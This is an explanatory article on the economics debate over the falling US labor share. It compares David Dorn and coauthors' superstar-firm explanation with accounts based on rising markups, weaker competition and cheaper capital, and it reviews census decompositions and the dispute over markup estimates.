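# The debate over David Dorn's superstar-firm explanation of the falling labor share

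## The falling labor share and four explanations for it

The labor share is the part of the value produced in an economy, industry or firm that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. For much of the twentieth century economists treated it as roughly constant, and in 1961 Nicholas Kaldor listed its stability among the basic facts of economic growth. In the United States it has fallen by about ten percentage points since 1980, and economists disagree about the cause. One leading explanation comes from David Dorn, an economist at the University of Zurich, and his coauthors David Autor, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen. Their 2020 paper, *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argues that sales have moved toward "superstar" firms, which are highly productive, hold large market shares and spend little of their revenue on labor. Other economists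 blame higher prices relative to costs, weaker competition, or cheaper machines and software.

### How far the share has fallen

The usual measure of the American labor share comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which divides workers' compensation in each quarter by that quarter's output. Its series covers the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy. In a 2017 table, the BLS put the share between 63.0% and 63.9% in the four quarters of 1980. The preliminary figure for the third quarter of 2026 is 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

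A lower figure, 52.8%, also circulates, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published for the second quarter and later revised. In the index form of the series, Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), the third quarter is 0.7% below the second. That puts the second quarter at about 53.4% and makes the third the record low. Because of such revisions, a 1980 figure from an old table is not strictly comparable with one from a new table, but the error looks small. S&P Global (2026) gives an average of 62.4% for the 1980s, and the 2017 table averages 62.5%.

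Most of the fall came after 2000. The share dipped in the mid-1990s, recovered, and stood at 62.8% at the end of 2000, barely lower than in 1980. It then dropped below 60% in 2005 and reached 56.0% at the end of 2011. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) describes another sharp fall after the pandemic, which followed a partial recovery. A good explanation therefore has to account for both the twenty years of near stability and the later decline.

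The level of the labor share depends on how it is measured, so figures from different series should not be combined into a single trend. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That ratio covers the whole economy and excludes what the self-employed earn from their own work. NBER's *Technological Dynamism and the Fall in Labor's Share* (2017), a summary of research by Dorn and his coauthors, reports a fall from about 67% to 61% over the period they study, 1982 to 2012.

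### Is the fall real?

Some of the decline in the labor share may be an artifact of accounting, and the classic difficulty is the income of the self-employed. A shop owner's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, but the official data record only the total. Statisticians must split it by assumption, as Giandrea and Sprague explain in *Estimating the US labor share* (2017). The BLS assumes that proprietors earn the average hourly compensation of employees for the hours they work, and it counts the rest as capital income. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a 2026 analysis for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, estimate that this method now assigns about half of proprietors' income to capital, up from less than a fifth in 1990. That change could by itself produce part of the measured decline in the labor share.

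The national accounts also count as income the rent that homeowners would pay to live in their own homes. This income involves no employer or worker, and it moves with property prices. Business owners can also pay themselves in profit rather than salary. And a gross measure of income includes depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, which nobody receives as income. DiSalvo and York put depreciation at nearly 17 cents of every dollar.

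They propose removing depreciation and taxes and looking at net private income. Employee compensation was about 69% of that income in the late 1940s, about 75% in the 1970s and 68.3% in the second quarter of 2026, so they conclude that talk of a record low is misleading. They have a point about the 1940s, but their own numbers still show a fall since 1980. Even if all proprietors' income is counted as labor income, which gives labor the largest possible share, capital's share of net income rises from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%.

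Autor and colleagues review these objections and report a general consensus that the decline is real and significant. They use the Economic Census, the government's survey of businesses, which covers only firms with employees, so neither homeowners nor the self-employed can distort the result. Owners who relabel their salaries still can, but the research that Autor and colleagues cite attributes only a minority of the decline to this relabeling. The objection about intangible capital (software, patents and other capital without physical form) is harder to answer. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng argued in 2018 that the labor share would have declined little if national accounts treated spending on intangibles as a current expense rather than as investment. Autor and colleagues respond that payroll has also fallen relative to sales, and this accounting choice does not mechanically affect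 that ratio.

Whether other rich countries share the decline is less settled. Autor and colleagues cite a study of 29 large countries in which labor's share fell between 1991 and 2014. Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon corrected for self-employment, housing income and the choice of start and end dates, and found no general decline across advanced economies. In their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019), they call the American experience after 2000 a puzzle. A decline across many countries would suggest a cause they share, such as technology, rather than American policy, which would be more plausible if the decline were mainly American.

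### Markups, concentration and an identity

The debate also involves two other quantities, markups and concentration. A firm's markup is its price divided by its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, so a markup of 1.2 means the price is 20% above marginal cost. Concentration is the share of an industry's sales made by its largest firms, usually the top four (CR4) or the top twenty (CR20). High concentration need not mean high markups, since a firm can win most of a market by charging low prices.

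A short equation links the markup to the labor share:

labor share = output elasticity of labor ÷ markup

The output elasticity of labor is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more labor. The equation follows from the way a firm keeps its costs down. Suppose an extra hour of work costs the wage *w* and adds *M* units of output. One more unit made with extra labor then costs *w*/*M*, and for a firm using the cheapest mix of inputs this equals marginal cost, *c*. So *w* = *c* × *M*. Now multiply both sides by the hours worked, *L*, and divide by the value of output, price *P* times quantity *Y*:

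*wL* / *PY* = (*c* / *P*) × (*ML* / *Y*)

The left side is the labor share. On the right, *c*/*P* is one divided by the markup, and *ML*/*Y* is the output elasticity of labor. The labor share equals this elasticity when a firm sells at marginal cost, and for a given elasticity it falls as the markup rises.

All this assumes that the firm takes the wage as given. An employer with few rivals for its workers can hold pay below what an extra hour of work adds, which economists call monopsony. The labor share then falls with no change in either the markup or the elasticity, and anyone applying the equation will mistake low wages for high prices. Ivan Kirov and James Traina found that American manufacturing workers earned about the value of what they added in 1972 and only half of it by 2014, according to a review of the research from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.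 In the same review, Patterson, one of Dorn's coauthors, cautions against inferring power over workers from power over customers, because a monopolist in computer chips still competes with other industries for engineers, lawyers and marketing staff.

### Three ways to lose five points

In a hypothetical economy, two firms each produce half of the value, and both have an output elasticity of labor of 0.66. Firm A has a markup of 1.1 and so a labor share of 60%, while Firm B has a markup of 1.65 and so a labor share of 40%. The average labor share is 50%, and it can fall to 45% in at least three ways.

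| | Labor share, Firm A | Labor share, Firm B | Firm B's weight | Average labor share | Weighted average markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.38 |
| Firm B grows at A's expense | 60% | 40% | 75% | 45% | 1.51 |
| Both markups rise by a ninth | 54% | 36% | 50% | 45% | 1.53 |
| The elasticity falls by a tenth | 54% | 36% | 50% | 45% | 1.38 |

When Firm B grows, workers at each firm still receive the same share of what their firm produces. The average labor share falls through reallocation alone, because Firm B has the lower labor share and now makes up more of total output. In the other two cases, the average falls because of a within-firm change, as each firm's own labor share declines.

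National statistics contain only the 45%, so the argument has moved to data on industries and firms. Economists can use payroll records for individual firms to tell the first route from the other two, but not to tell a rise in markups from a fall in the elasticity, since both leave Firm A at 54% and Firm B at 36%. To tell those two apart, they have to estimate markups or elasticities, because firms do not report marginal cost.

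### The four explanations

**Superstar firms.** Autor, Dorn, Katz, Patterson and Van Reenen (2020) favor the first route. They argue that some change has favored the most productive firms in each industry. Buyers may compare prices more easily online, imports may have made competition tougher, or software and data may be most profitable at large scale. Walmart, for instance, spent heavily on technology to track its supply chain and inventory, which smaller retailers could hardly match. The most productive firms already had higher markups and lower labor shares, so the average labor share fell as they grew. On this view, rising concentration is largely a result of competition, although the coauthors accept that a firm that wins fairly may later use its position to keep rivals out.

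**Rising markups.** Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) use the accounts of publicly listed American companies to estimate that the average markup over marginal cost rose from between 21% and 34% in the 1960s and 1970s to 61% by 2016. Part of the increase covered higher fixed costs, but the average profit rate also rose, from 1% to 8%. If prices rise relative to marginal costs and the elasticity of output with respect to labor doesn't change, the labor share must fall.

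**Weakening competition.** Philippon, with Robin Döttling and Germán Gutiérrez, argued in 2017 that large American firms owe their position to lax antitrust enforcement. With less pressure from rivals, these firms can raise their markups without getting any better at what they do. Autor and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because they see similar trends in Europe, where authorities have been tougher on large firms, and because the industries becoming more concentrated also appear to be growing more productive. They accept that it may matter in some industries, such as healthcare.

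**Capital deepening.** Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued in 2014 that firms replaced workers with equipment, especially information technology, because it had become much cheaper relative to labor. This is the third route, a fall in the output elasticity of labor. It does not require market power, but the elasticity of substitution must exceed 1. This elasticity measures how readily firms swap labor for capital when their relative price changes. If it is below 1, firms buy more of the cheaper capital but not enough to raise capital's share of income. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated a value above 1, but most other estimates are below 1, and the elasticity is hard to measure.

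These accounts overlap. The superstar account itself predicts a rise in the average markup, so such a rise is not evidence against it. In the table, the weighted average rises from 1.38 to 1.51 when Firm B grows, although neither firm changes its markup. This increase is almost as large as the one that occurs when both firms raise their markups. Autor and colleagues therefore treat De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger's finding that the average markup rose as support. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger also find that the median firm's markup did not change and that a few firms at the top account for the increase in the average.

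The parties largely agree that markups and concentration went up. They disagree about why, and about whether most firms changed or only a few. A simple average of markups, which counts every firm equally, helps with the second question. In the example, it stays at 1.38 when Firm B grows and rises to 1.53 when both firms raise their markups. In an intermediate case, a handful of large firms raise their markups while the others keep theirs the same. Economists have to follow the same firms over time to distinguish this case from reallocation.

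## What census records of firms show about superstar firms

Autor and colleagues tested their explanation on census records that follow American firms over three decades. They first built a formal model to explain how tougher competition could lower the labor share, as they argue it may have done. Tougher competition normally reduces markups, and lower markups raise the labor share.

### How tougher competition can lower the labor share

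In the model, entrepreneurs pay to enter an industry before learning how productive their firms will be. More productive firms have lower costs, charge lower prices and sell more. They also have higher markups, because buyers become less sensitive to price as prices fall, so a low-cost firm does not have to pass on all of its savings. For example, a firm with a marginal cost of $10 might charge $11, a markup of 1.1, while a more efficient rival with a marginal cost of $6 might charge $9, a markup of 1.5. If both have the same output elasticity of labor, the more efficient firm has the lower labor share.

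If competition increases, perhaps because the market opens to foreign firms or because buyers can compare products more easily, the least productive firms close. The survivors cut their markups, which raises the labor share at each one. But sales also move toward the most productive firms, where the labor share is lowest, which pulls the average labor share down.

In the two-firm economy from the previous section, the average labor share can rise or fall when both firms' markups fall, depending on how much Firm B's weight grows. Suppose Firm A's markup falls from 1.1 to 1.05 and Firm B's from 1.65 to 1.6, so that their labor shares rise to about 63% and 41%. If Firm B's weight grows from 50% to 55%, the average labor share rises to 51%. If it grows to 75%, the average falls to about 47%.

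In the full model, the change in the aggregate labor share depends on how unequal firms are in productivity. Economists often assume that productivity follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few firms are far more productive than the rest. Under that assumption, the two effects cancel exactly and the labor share does not change. It falls only if productivity is more skewed than that, and it rises if productivity is less skewed. (On logarithmic scales, the density of a Pareto distribution is a straight line, and the labor share falls if the actual density bends upward.) Nobody can observe the distribution from which new firms draw their productivity, so the model allows for a fall in the labor share but does not guarantee one.

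Other changes could produce the same pattern. Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, and the scale advantages of software would also concentrate sales in a few firms. New entry barriers could too, with much worse consequences for consumers. Autor and colleagues reason that weaker competition would have raised markups and lowered labor shares at firms throughout an industry, whereas superstar firms could lower the average while the typical firm's labor share hardly fell. This test cannot rule out an entry barrier that protects only the leading firms, because that would also leave the typical firm's labor share unchanged.

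### Concentration rose where the labor share fell

Autor and colleagues used the Economic Census, which takes place every five years, from 1982 to 2012. They sorted businesses into 676 industries in six sectors, which make up about 80% of employment and GDP. Their data for finance, and for utilities and transportation, begin in 1992. Only manufacturers report enough to calculate value added, so the coauthors divided payroll by sales in the other sectors. This measure is cruder because sales include the cost of what a firm buys from others. In finance, even sales are hard to define.

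Average sales concentration rose in all six sectors. The four largest firms' average share of an industry's sales rose by about 1 percentage point every five years in manufacturing and by 2.3 points in retail. The largest firms' share of employment rose more slowly than their share of sales. Unlike Amazon, most of these firms did not grow by expanding into more industries. The largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average in 1982, but in fewer than nine by 2012. In every sector, firms with a larger share of their industry's sales tended to have lower labor shares, as the model requires.

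The coauthors then compared changes across industries. In manufacturing, a 1-point increase in CR4 over five years was associated with a 0.148-point fall in the labor share. The link held when they counted health insurance and other benefits as pay, controlled for imports or for initial capital intensity, and allowed each industry its own trend. They also found a negative link in the other five sectors. Across the economy, the link was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries. It disappeared when they measured concentration by employment, but they do not see this as a problem because a firm such as Google can dominate a market with relatively few workers.

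None of this identifies a cause. If an industry's leading firms automate, for instance, they may gain sales and cut payrolls at the same time, so that concentration rises and the labor share falls without either causing the other. Import competition, one of the possible triggers in the model, does not explain the decline well. Labor shares tended, if anything, to rise in manufacturing industries with more exposure to Chinese imports, because payroll fell by less than value added.

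### Dividing up the fall in manufacturing

Payroll fell by 16.07 percentage points as a share of manufacturing value added between 1982 and 2012. To separate reallocation from within-firm change, Autor and colleagues adapted a method that Marc Melitz and Saso Polanec had developed for studying productivity. It starts from the firms that survive from one census to the next, whose combined labor share is

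*S* = *S̄* + Σ (*ωᵢ* − *ω̄*)(*Sᵢ* − *S̄*)

Here *Sᵢ* is the labor share of firm *i* and *ωᵢ* is its weight in total value added. The bars mark simple averages. The sum is negative when large firms have low labor shares, and it becomes more negative as those firms grow. The method counts a change in *S̄* as within-firm change and a change in the sum as reallocation, with separate terms for firms that close or open.

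| Sector and measure | Surviving firms' own change | Reallocation among survivors | Exit | Entry | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, payroll ÷ value added | −2.93 | −13.15 | −5.14 | +5.15 | −16.07 |
| Manufacturing, payroll ÷ sales | −1.71 | −4.54 | −4.94 | +4.46 | −6.73 |
| Retail, payroll ÷ sales | +4.39 | −5.44 | −1.10 | +1.29 | −0.85 |
| Wholesale, payroll ÷ sales | +4.66 | −4.59 | −1.97 | +1.82 | −0.08 |
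| Services, payroll ÷ sales | +1.73 | −0.76 | +1.57 | −2.30 | +0.23 |
| Utilities and transportation, payroll ÷ sales (from 1992) | +0.37 | −3.25 | +0.36 | +0.69 | −1.83 |
| Finance, payroll ÷ sales (from 1992) | +4.92 | −0.75 | −2.89 | +1.98 | +3.25 |

*All figures are in percentage points.*

Reallocation among surviving firms accounts for most of the fall in manufacturing's labor share. Firms that closed tended to have high labor shares, so their exit lowered the total, but new firms also had high labor shares, and the two effects offset each other. In the other five sectors, the average surviving firm's labor share rose while reallocation pulled the total down. The model predicts this pattern when competition gets tougher, and a general rise in market power would not produce it. However, the total fell little in those sectors. Payroll relative to sales hardly changed in wholesale and services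 and rose in finance, though the national accounts show a clearer decline.

The reallocation column also includes some changes within firms. For example, ten firms might all have a labor share of 60%, with one producing 55% of their total value and the others 5% each. If the large firm cuts its labor share to 40%, the combined labor share falls by 11 percentage points, although no sales have moved between firms. The simple average falls by only 2 points, so the method assigns the other 9 to reallocation.

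Autor and colleagues also used methods that weight each firm's own change by its size. Reallocation still mattered a great deal, but within-firm change mattered more than in the main method, and it came mainly from the largest firms. They also found a link between rising concentration and within-firm declines with these methods, but not with the main one. In another check, they separated shifts between industries from shifts between firms in the same industry. Reallocation within industries accounted for 7.9 of manufacturing's 16.1 points, and shifts between industries accounted for 2.2. The remaining 6 points or so came from within-firm change, entry and exit, so the 13-point figure overstates how much leading firms gained at the expense of their direct competitors.

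### Plants whose labor shares fell as they grew

Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, followed individual manufacturing plants from 1967 to 2012. They also found that the typical plant's labor share rose slightly while the total fell, from 61% to 41%. They calculated that after 1982 the total would have fallen by 4 percentage points instead of 22 if each plant's weight in the total had stayed at its 1982 level, and would have risen from 55% to 60% if only the weights had changed.

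Those two calculations cover only plants that stayed open throughout, which produced about a twelfth of manufacturing value added. But when Kehrig and Vincent repeated the second calculation with all plants, including those that opened or closed, the calculated labor share fell by just 1 point, while the actual share fell by 19. The decline came from plants whose labor shares dropped while they grew, which Kehrig and Vincent call "rising stars", rather than from the growth of plants that already had low labor shares in 1982.

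This finding counts against the simplest superstar explanation, in which firms like Firm B have low labor shares from the start and grow relative to other firms. It is consistent with another version, in which a firm makes some advance that lets it both sell more and charge a higher markup. Kehrig and Vincent looked at prices to learn what kind of advance it might be. A firm that becomes more efficient should cut its prices, but plants in the lowest fifth of their industry by labor share charged about 21% more than other plants for the same narrowly defined products, and their prices had risen as their labor shares fell. These plants did not pay lower wages than others, so monopsony is an unlikely cause. Kehrig and Vincent conclude that the main cause was demand, created for example by a popular brand or a successful new product.

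The price evidence is thin because it covers only 4% of the product records, all for goods with a meaningful unit of quantity, such as certain chemicals and metals. Even among plants with labor shares below 25%, higher prices explain only about half of their advantage in sales per worker, and greater physical output per worker explains the rest. So efficiency still matters, and Autor and colleagues say that better quality, as well as lower costs, can make a firm a superstar.

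A low labor share was also temporary. Only 42% of the plants in the lowest fifth were still there five years later, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Their labor shares had typically fallen by 18 points relative to other plants in the five years before, and they regained about 15 in the five years after. The largest companies, by contrast, have become more likely to remain among the largest. Autor and colleagues found that 82% of the 500 largest listed American firms by sales in 2015 had been in the group five years earlier, compared with 66% of those in the group in 2000. The two findings are compatible because a firm can remain among the largest by sales while its labor share recovers.

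### Markups and productivity

Autor and colleagues also estimated markups from the census of manufacturers. The simplest of their four methods divides a firm's sales by its total costs. The others use a statistical estimate of an input's output elasticity and divide it by that input's share of sales. In all four, the average markup weighted by firm size rose considerably, while the median was flat or fell. The size of the rise depends heavily on the method. The weighted average went from 1.31 to about 1.53 by the simplest method and from about 1.2 to 1.8 by one of the others. The lack of a rise in the median is evidence against a general loss of competition. Autor and colleagues attribute the rise in the average both to sales moving toward the largest firms and to higher markups at those firms.

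Their case that superstar firms earned their position rests partly on productivity. Manufacturing industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in patents per worker and in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs combined. The correlation between TFP growth and the rise in CR4 is statistically significant, but at 0.055 it is too weak to show that innovation drove most of the increase in concentration.

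Another of their results suggests entrenchment. They measured how fast new ideas spread by how soon later patents cite a given patent. Where ideas had begun to spread more slowly, concentration rose more and the labor share fell more. Leading firms may have become better at keeping rivals from copying them. The results don't rule out that these firms won their markets fairly and then put up entry barriers.

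### How much of the fall superstar firms explain

The coauthors offer two rough estimates and call both highly speculative. In one, they use the link between concentration and the labor share across industries to estimate how far concentration alone would have lowered the labor share. Outside finance, it would account for 0.97 points of a 1.86-point fall in payroll relative to sales, or about half. In manufacturing, it would account for only a tenth of the fall over the whole period, but over a third after 1997.

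Explaining "half" of the fall is a modest result, because the method treats a correlation as a cause and the fall is less than 2 points. In manufacturing, where the labor share fell much more, concentration rose too slowly to explain much of the decline. CR4, the combined sales share of an industry's four largest firms, rose by about 1 point every five years. With a coefficient of 0.148, that implies a fall in the labor share of 0.15 points per period, while the average fall was about 2.2 points of value added. Reallocation can still have the large role shown in the table, because value can move toward firms with low labor shares without raising CR4.

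The other estimate uses markups and covers only manufacturing. The rise in the weighted average markup can account for between two-fifths and all of the fall in the labor share, depending on how the coauthors measure markups. Weighting firms by inputs instead of output lowers the bottom of that range to 18.5%. They believe the markup estimate probably overstates the role of superstar firms, because the labor share enters some of the markup calculations. The estimate based on concentration may understate their role, since concentration is a coarse measure of what superstar firms do.

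### National industries are not markets

All these tests measure concentration within national industries, but a customer looking for a hardware store cares about the stores nearby. If a national chain opens a branch in a town with one hardware store, the chain's national share rises while the town gains a competitor. In *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2018) found that concentration across the American economy rose nationally and fell locally between 1990 and 2014. When a top firm opened a new site, local concentration stayed lower for at least seven years. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues later reported that both trends were weaker when they left out the largest firm in each industry, so the biggest firms had helped make local markets less concentrated.

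Three of Dorn's coauthors on the superstar-firm paper take a different view of local sales. *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* (Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen, 2023) extends the census analysis to 2017. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, scaled so that a single seller scores 100 and four equal sellers score 25.

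| Index, average across industries | 1992 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| National sales | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| National employment | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Sales within a county | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| Employment within a county | 33.3 | 31.0 |

They trace the disagreement to the data. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues used a commercial database that underrepresents very large firms and whose compilers often estimate a firm's sales from its number of employees. The law requires firms to report their sales to the Census Bureau, so the census figures are more trustworthy on this point.

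Both teams find that local employment became less concentrated. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen attribute this to jobs moving from manufacturing, where a few employers often dominate a county, to services. If every industry had kept its 1992 share of employment, local employment concentration would have risen by 9% instead of falling by 7%. Workers who can switch industries may therefore have more potential employers than before, while those whose skills suit only one industry may have fewer.

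Even a county-level industry only approximates a market. It may combine products that no buyer would substitute for one another, and the census leaves out sales by foreign firms that ship directly to American buyers. Concentration may also change differently in product markets than in industries. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) cites work by Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang for the point that large firms can expand into more markets and make each one less concentrated, even as their share of the whole economy grows.

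Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann themselves raise a problem of timing. In their tax statistics for 1918 to 2018, the largest 1% of American corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% at the end. In manufacturing, concentration rose faster before the 1970s than after, but Kehrig and Vincent date the long decline in manufacturing's labor share to the early 1980s. Concentration can therefore grow without reducing the labor share. In 1967, plants with labor shares between 50% and 80% still produced most of manufacturing's value added, but by 2012 plants with labor shares below 32% produced half of it. A complete explanation has to account for why so much production moved to plants that pay so little of its value to workers, and why this began only around 1980.

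## Whether company accounts show rising markups or more capital

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimate in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* that the average markup of listed American companies began to rise around 1980, when manufacturing's labor share began its long decline. Their main evidence comes from annual company accounts, which cover every sector of the economy, including the services that the census measures crudely. But accounts contain no prices or marginal costs, so economists have to infer markups with a formula. In 2025 three other economists showed that the result depends heavily on which companies are included.

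### From accounts to markups

The formula rearranges the equation that links the labor share to the markup. Robert Hall showed in the 1980s that the same equation holds for any input a firm can adjust freely at a given price, so that

markup = output elasticity of the input × (sales ÷ spending on the input)

De Loecker and colleagues use cost of goods sold (COGS) to estimate markups. COGS covers materials, production workers' pay and factory overhead, but not selling, general and administrative expenses (SG&A), such as marketing, research and executives' salaries. A firm with sales of $100 million, COGS of $70 million and an output elasticity of 0.85 has a markup of 0.85 × 100/70, or 1.21. If its COGS later falls to $53 million while its sales and elasticity stay the same, its markup rises to 1.60.

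Sales and COGS appear in the accounts, but the elasticity has to be estimated. De Loecker and colleagues estimate it from how sales vary with COGS and capital among firms in the same broad sector, and they give every firm in that sector and year the same value. The upward trend hardly depends on these estimates. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, points out that the markup rises by a similar amount if the elasticity is held at 0.85 throughout. Most of the increase comes from a fall in COGS relative to sales.

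The average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. About two-thirds of the rise came from reallocation toward firms with high markups, and about one-third came from higher markups within firms. Over the same period, overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total costs.

De Loecker and colleagues describe the reallocation as consistent with the superstar account, and they too find that large firms with low labor shares drive the national decline. Autor, Dorn and their coauthors start from productivity, whereas De Loecker and colleagues treat growing market power as the common cause of large firms' growth and the falling labor share, without taking a position on where that power came from. The third of the markup increase that occurred within firms matters most here because, of the two explanations, only a general loss of competition requires it.

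### The missing companies

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, a comment with the same title as the original article, ran the original article's code and found two exclusions that the article never mentions. The code drops any observation (one company in one year) that lacks a figure for capital or for SG&A. This removes about 97,000 observations, or 27% of the total.

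The difference comes from excluding companies that do not report selling, general and administrative expenses (SG&A), although the markup formula does not use SG&A. American accounting rules do not require companies to report it separately, and Ford, Delta, Citigroup and UPS have not always done so. Companies without the figure tend to have a higher cost of goods sold relative to sales, and therefore lower markups, than companies that report it, and this gap has widened over time. Leaving them out makes the average markup rise faster.

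With these companies restored, the average rises slowly until 2008, then jumps, and ends close to the original figure for 2016. Nearly all of the increase comes from finance and insurance, and much of that is due to accounting. The database counts the interest a lender receives as sales but usually doesn't include the interest it pays in COGS. Measured this way, the markup of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Finance also grew from 1% of all sales in the database in 1955 to more than 15% in 2016, which gave such figures more weight in the average. Excluding finance departs less from the original than it may seem, because the unstated rules had already removed 89% of the sector by sales.

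| | Original sample | Full sample without finance |
|---|---|---|
| Average markup | 1.21 in 1980, 1.61 in 2016 | Just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s, about 1.35 in 2016 |
| Median markup | Flat | Slightly down |
| Markups within firms | Up | Down |
| Reallocation to high-markup firms | Two-thirds of the rise | More than the whole rise |
| Markups in the top tenth | Up sharply | Up about half as much |

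The full sample may also understate some markups, because a company that reports no SG&A may be counting some of those costs under COGS. Benkard and colleagues found no systematic problem with these records, and the share of companies that omit SG&A has stayed at around a fifth since 1970. A change in reporting habits is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in trends, but the two groups' cost figures may still not be comparable.

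De Loecker and colleagues checked their results against census data, but the check supports those results less than they suggested. For manufacturing, their census estimates follow the full sample more closely than the restricted sample. For wholesale, the census markup falls from 14 to 6 between 1982 and 2012, while the markup from company accounts stays near 1.15. It is hard to imagine a wholesaler charging 14 times its marginal cost, so these figures reflect the estimation method more than wholesalers' actual markups.

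### Pharmaceuticals and the later rounds

The original authors replied in October 2025. In their abstract, which appears in a Japanese blog post by himaginary (2025), *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*, they blame outliers in a single industry, pharmaceuticals. Some small drug companies report costs but almost no sales. The formula uses one elasticity for a whole sector, so if these firms distort it, they distort the markup of every company in the sector. Pharmaceuticals belong to a manufacturing sector that makes up 18% of all sales in the database. The authors say the original results hold with other ways of handling the small firms.

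Benkard and colleagues answered by removing the entire pharmaceutical industry from every step of the calculation, and the average markup barely changed. They explain that the industry has outliers with high markups as well as low ones, and that the reply had dropped only the low ones. In an earlier rejoinder, which himaginary summarizes, they reported that even without the low-sales firms, the markup rose by only half as much as in the original article.

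The rejoinder is more convincing than the reply. According to Benkard and colleagues, the reply does not dispute that the code dropped 27% of the data. Distorted elasticities also could not explain the whole disagreement, because the elasticities account for only about half of the gap between the original sample and the full sample without finance. The other half comes from the ratio of sales to COGS, which requires no estimation.

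The original authors still hold their view. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2026), in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, use data on markups, costs and the creation and growth of firms to separate changes in technology from changes in the number of potential competitors. In Horwich's (2026) summary, *Welfare gains from top firms' productivity substantially reduced by their increased market power*, productivity gains went to fewer firms, markups rose sharply at leading incumbents, and the cost of technology made it harder for new firms to enter. This explanation is closer to the superstar account than to the usual story of lax antitrust, but the analysis uses a series of markups as an input, so its conclusions depend on the accuracy of that series.

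### Why falling markups within firms matter

In the full sample, existing firms' markups fell on average, while sales moved toward firms whose markups were already higher. The superstar model predicts this pattern when competition gets tougher, whereas a general loss of competition would have raised existing firms' markups. Miller, who wrote the comment with two co-authors, had argued in 2024 that even the original estimates did not clearly point to weak antitrust enforcement, because markups had grown so little within firms.

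The match with the superstar account is incomplete because that account is about firms within an industry, while some of the reallocation in the full sample is toward industries with higher markups. Benkard and colleagues suggest a shift toward technologies that use more capital, or toward new markets with less competition.

Even a rise in the markup from 1.30 to 1.35 could account for much of the fall in the labor share. Suppose a firm has sales of $100 and pays $50 to suppliers, leaving value added of $50. If it raises its markup from 1.30 to 1.35 purely by raising its price, and sells the same quantity, its sales grow to about $104 and its value added to about $54. If its wage bill stays the same, the labor share of value added falls by 7%. The BLS labor share fell by about a tenth between the 1980s and the end of 2011. In the same calculation, a rise from 1.21 to 1.61 lowers the labor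 share by 40%, far more than the national decline, which suggests that the original estimates explain too much. The calculation gives only a sense of scale, because it treats the whole economy as one firm and ignores suppliers' own price increases.

### The markup as a residual

Both sides of this exchange use the same formula. In their review of the method, *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) call its result a residual. The markup is whatever the estimated elasticity doesn't explain about an input's share of sales, so any mistake about technology, costs or wages ends up in the markup.

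In the original data, the elasticities explain only about 4% of the variation in cost of goods sold (COGS) as a share of sales, and the other 96% is attributed to markups. The elasticities explain none of the variation within a sector in a given year, because every firm there has the same elasticity. Suppose one manufacturer assembles its products by hand and a rival uses robots. The rival spends less on production workers and more on machines, whose purchase price is not in COGS. The rival will therefore appear to have a higher markup even if both firms earn the same profit.

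Fernald and colleagues collect several studies that calculated markups in more than one way from the same American data. James Traina changed which costs he counted as the input. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Cody Tuttle changed how finely they divided industries when estimating elasticities, and Mert Demirer allowed for technology that specifically makes labor more productive.

| Study and data | Choice | Markup at start | Markup at end |
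|---|---|---|---|
| Traina, listed firms, 1950–2016 | COGS only | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| | COGS and SG&A | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Foster and coauthors, manufacturing plants, 1977–2012 | Broad industries | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| | Narrow industries | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Demirer, manufacturers, 1961–2018 | Technology neutral between inputs | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| | Technology can favor labor | 1.25 | 1.30 |

In each case the rise shrinks or disappears under the second choice. Traina's result is open to challenge, since De Loecker and colleagues still found a rise, from 0.98 to 1.32, when they treated overhead as a separate input. That version has its own problems, however, because a markup of 0.98 would mean that the average firm in 1980 sold below marginal cost.

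Employers' power over wages can also inflate measured markups. If an employer pays $20 for an hour of work that is worth $30 to it, a markup calculated from labor costs will be one and a half times the true one. Using cost of goods sold (COGS), which combines wages with materials, reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

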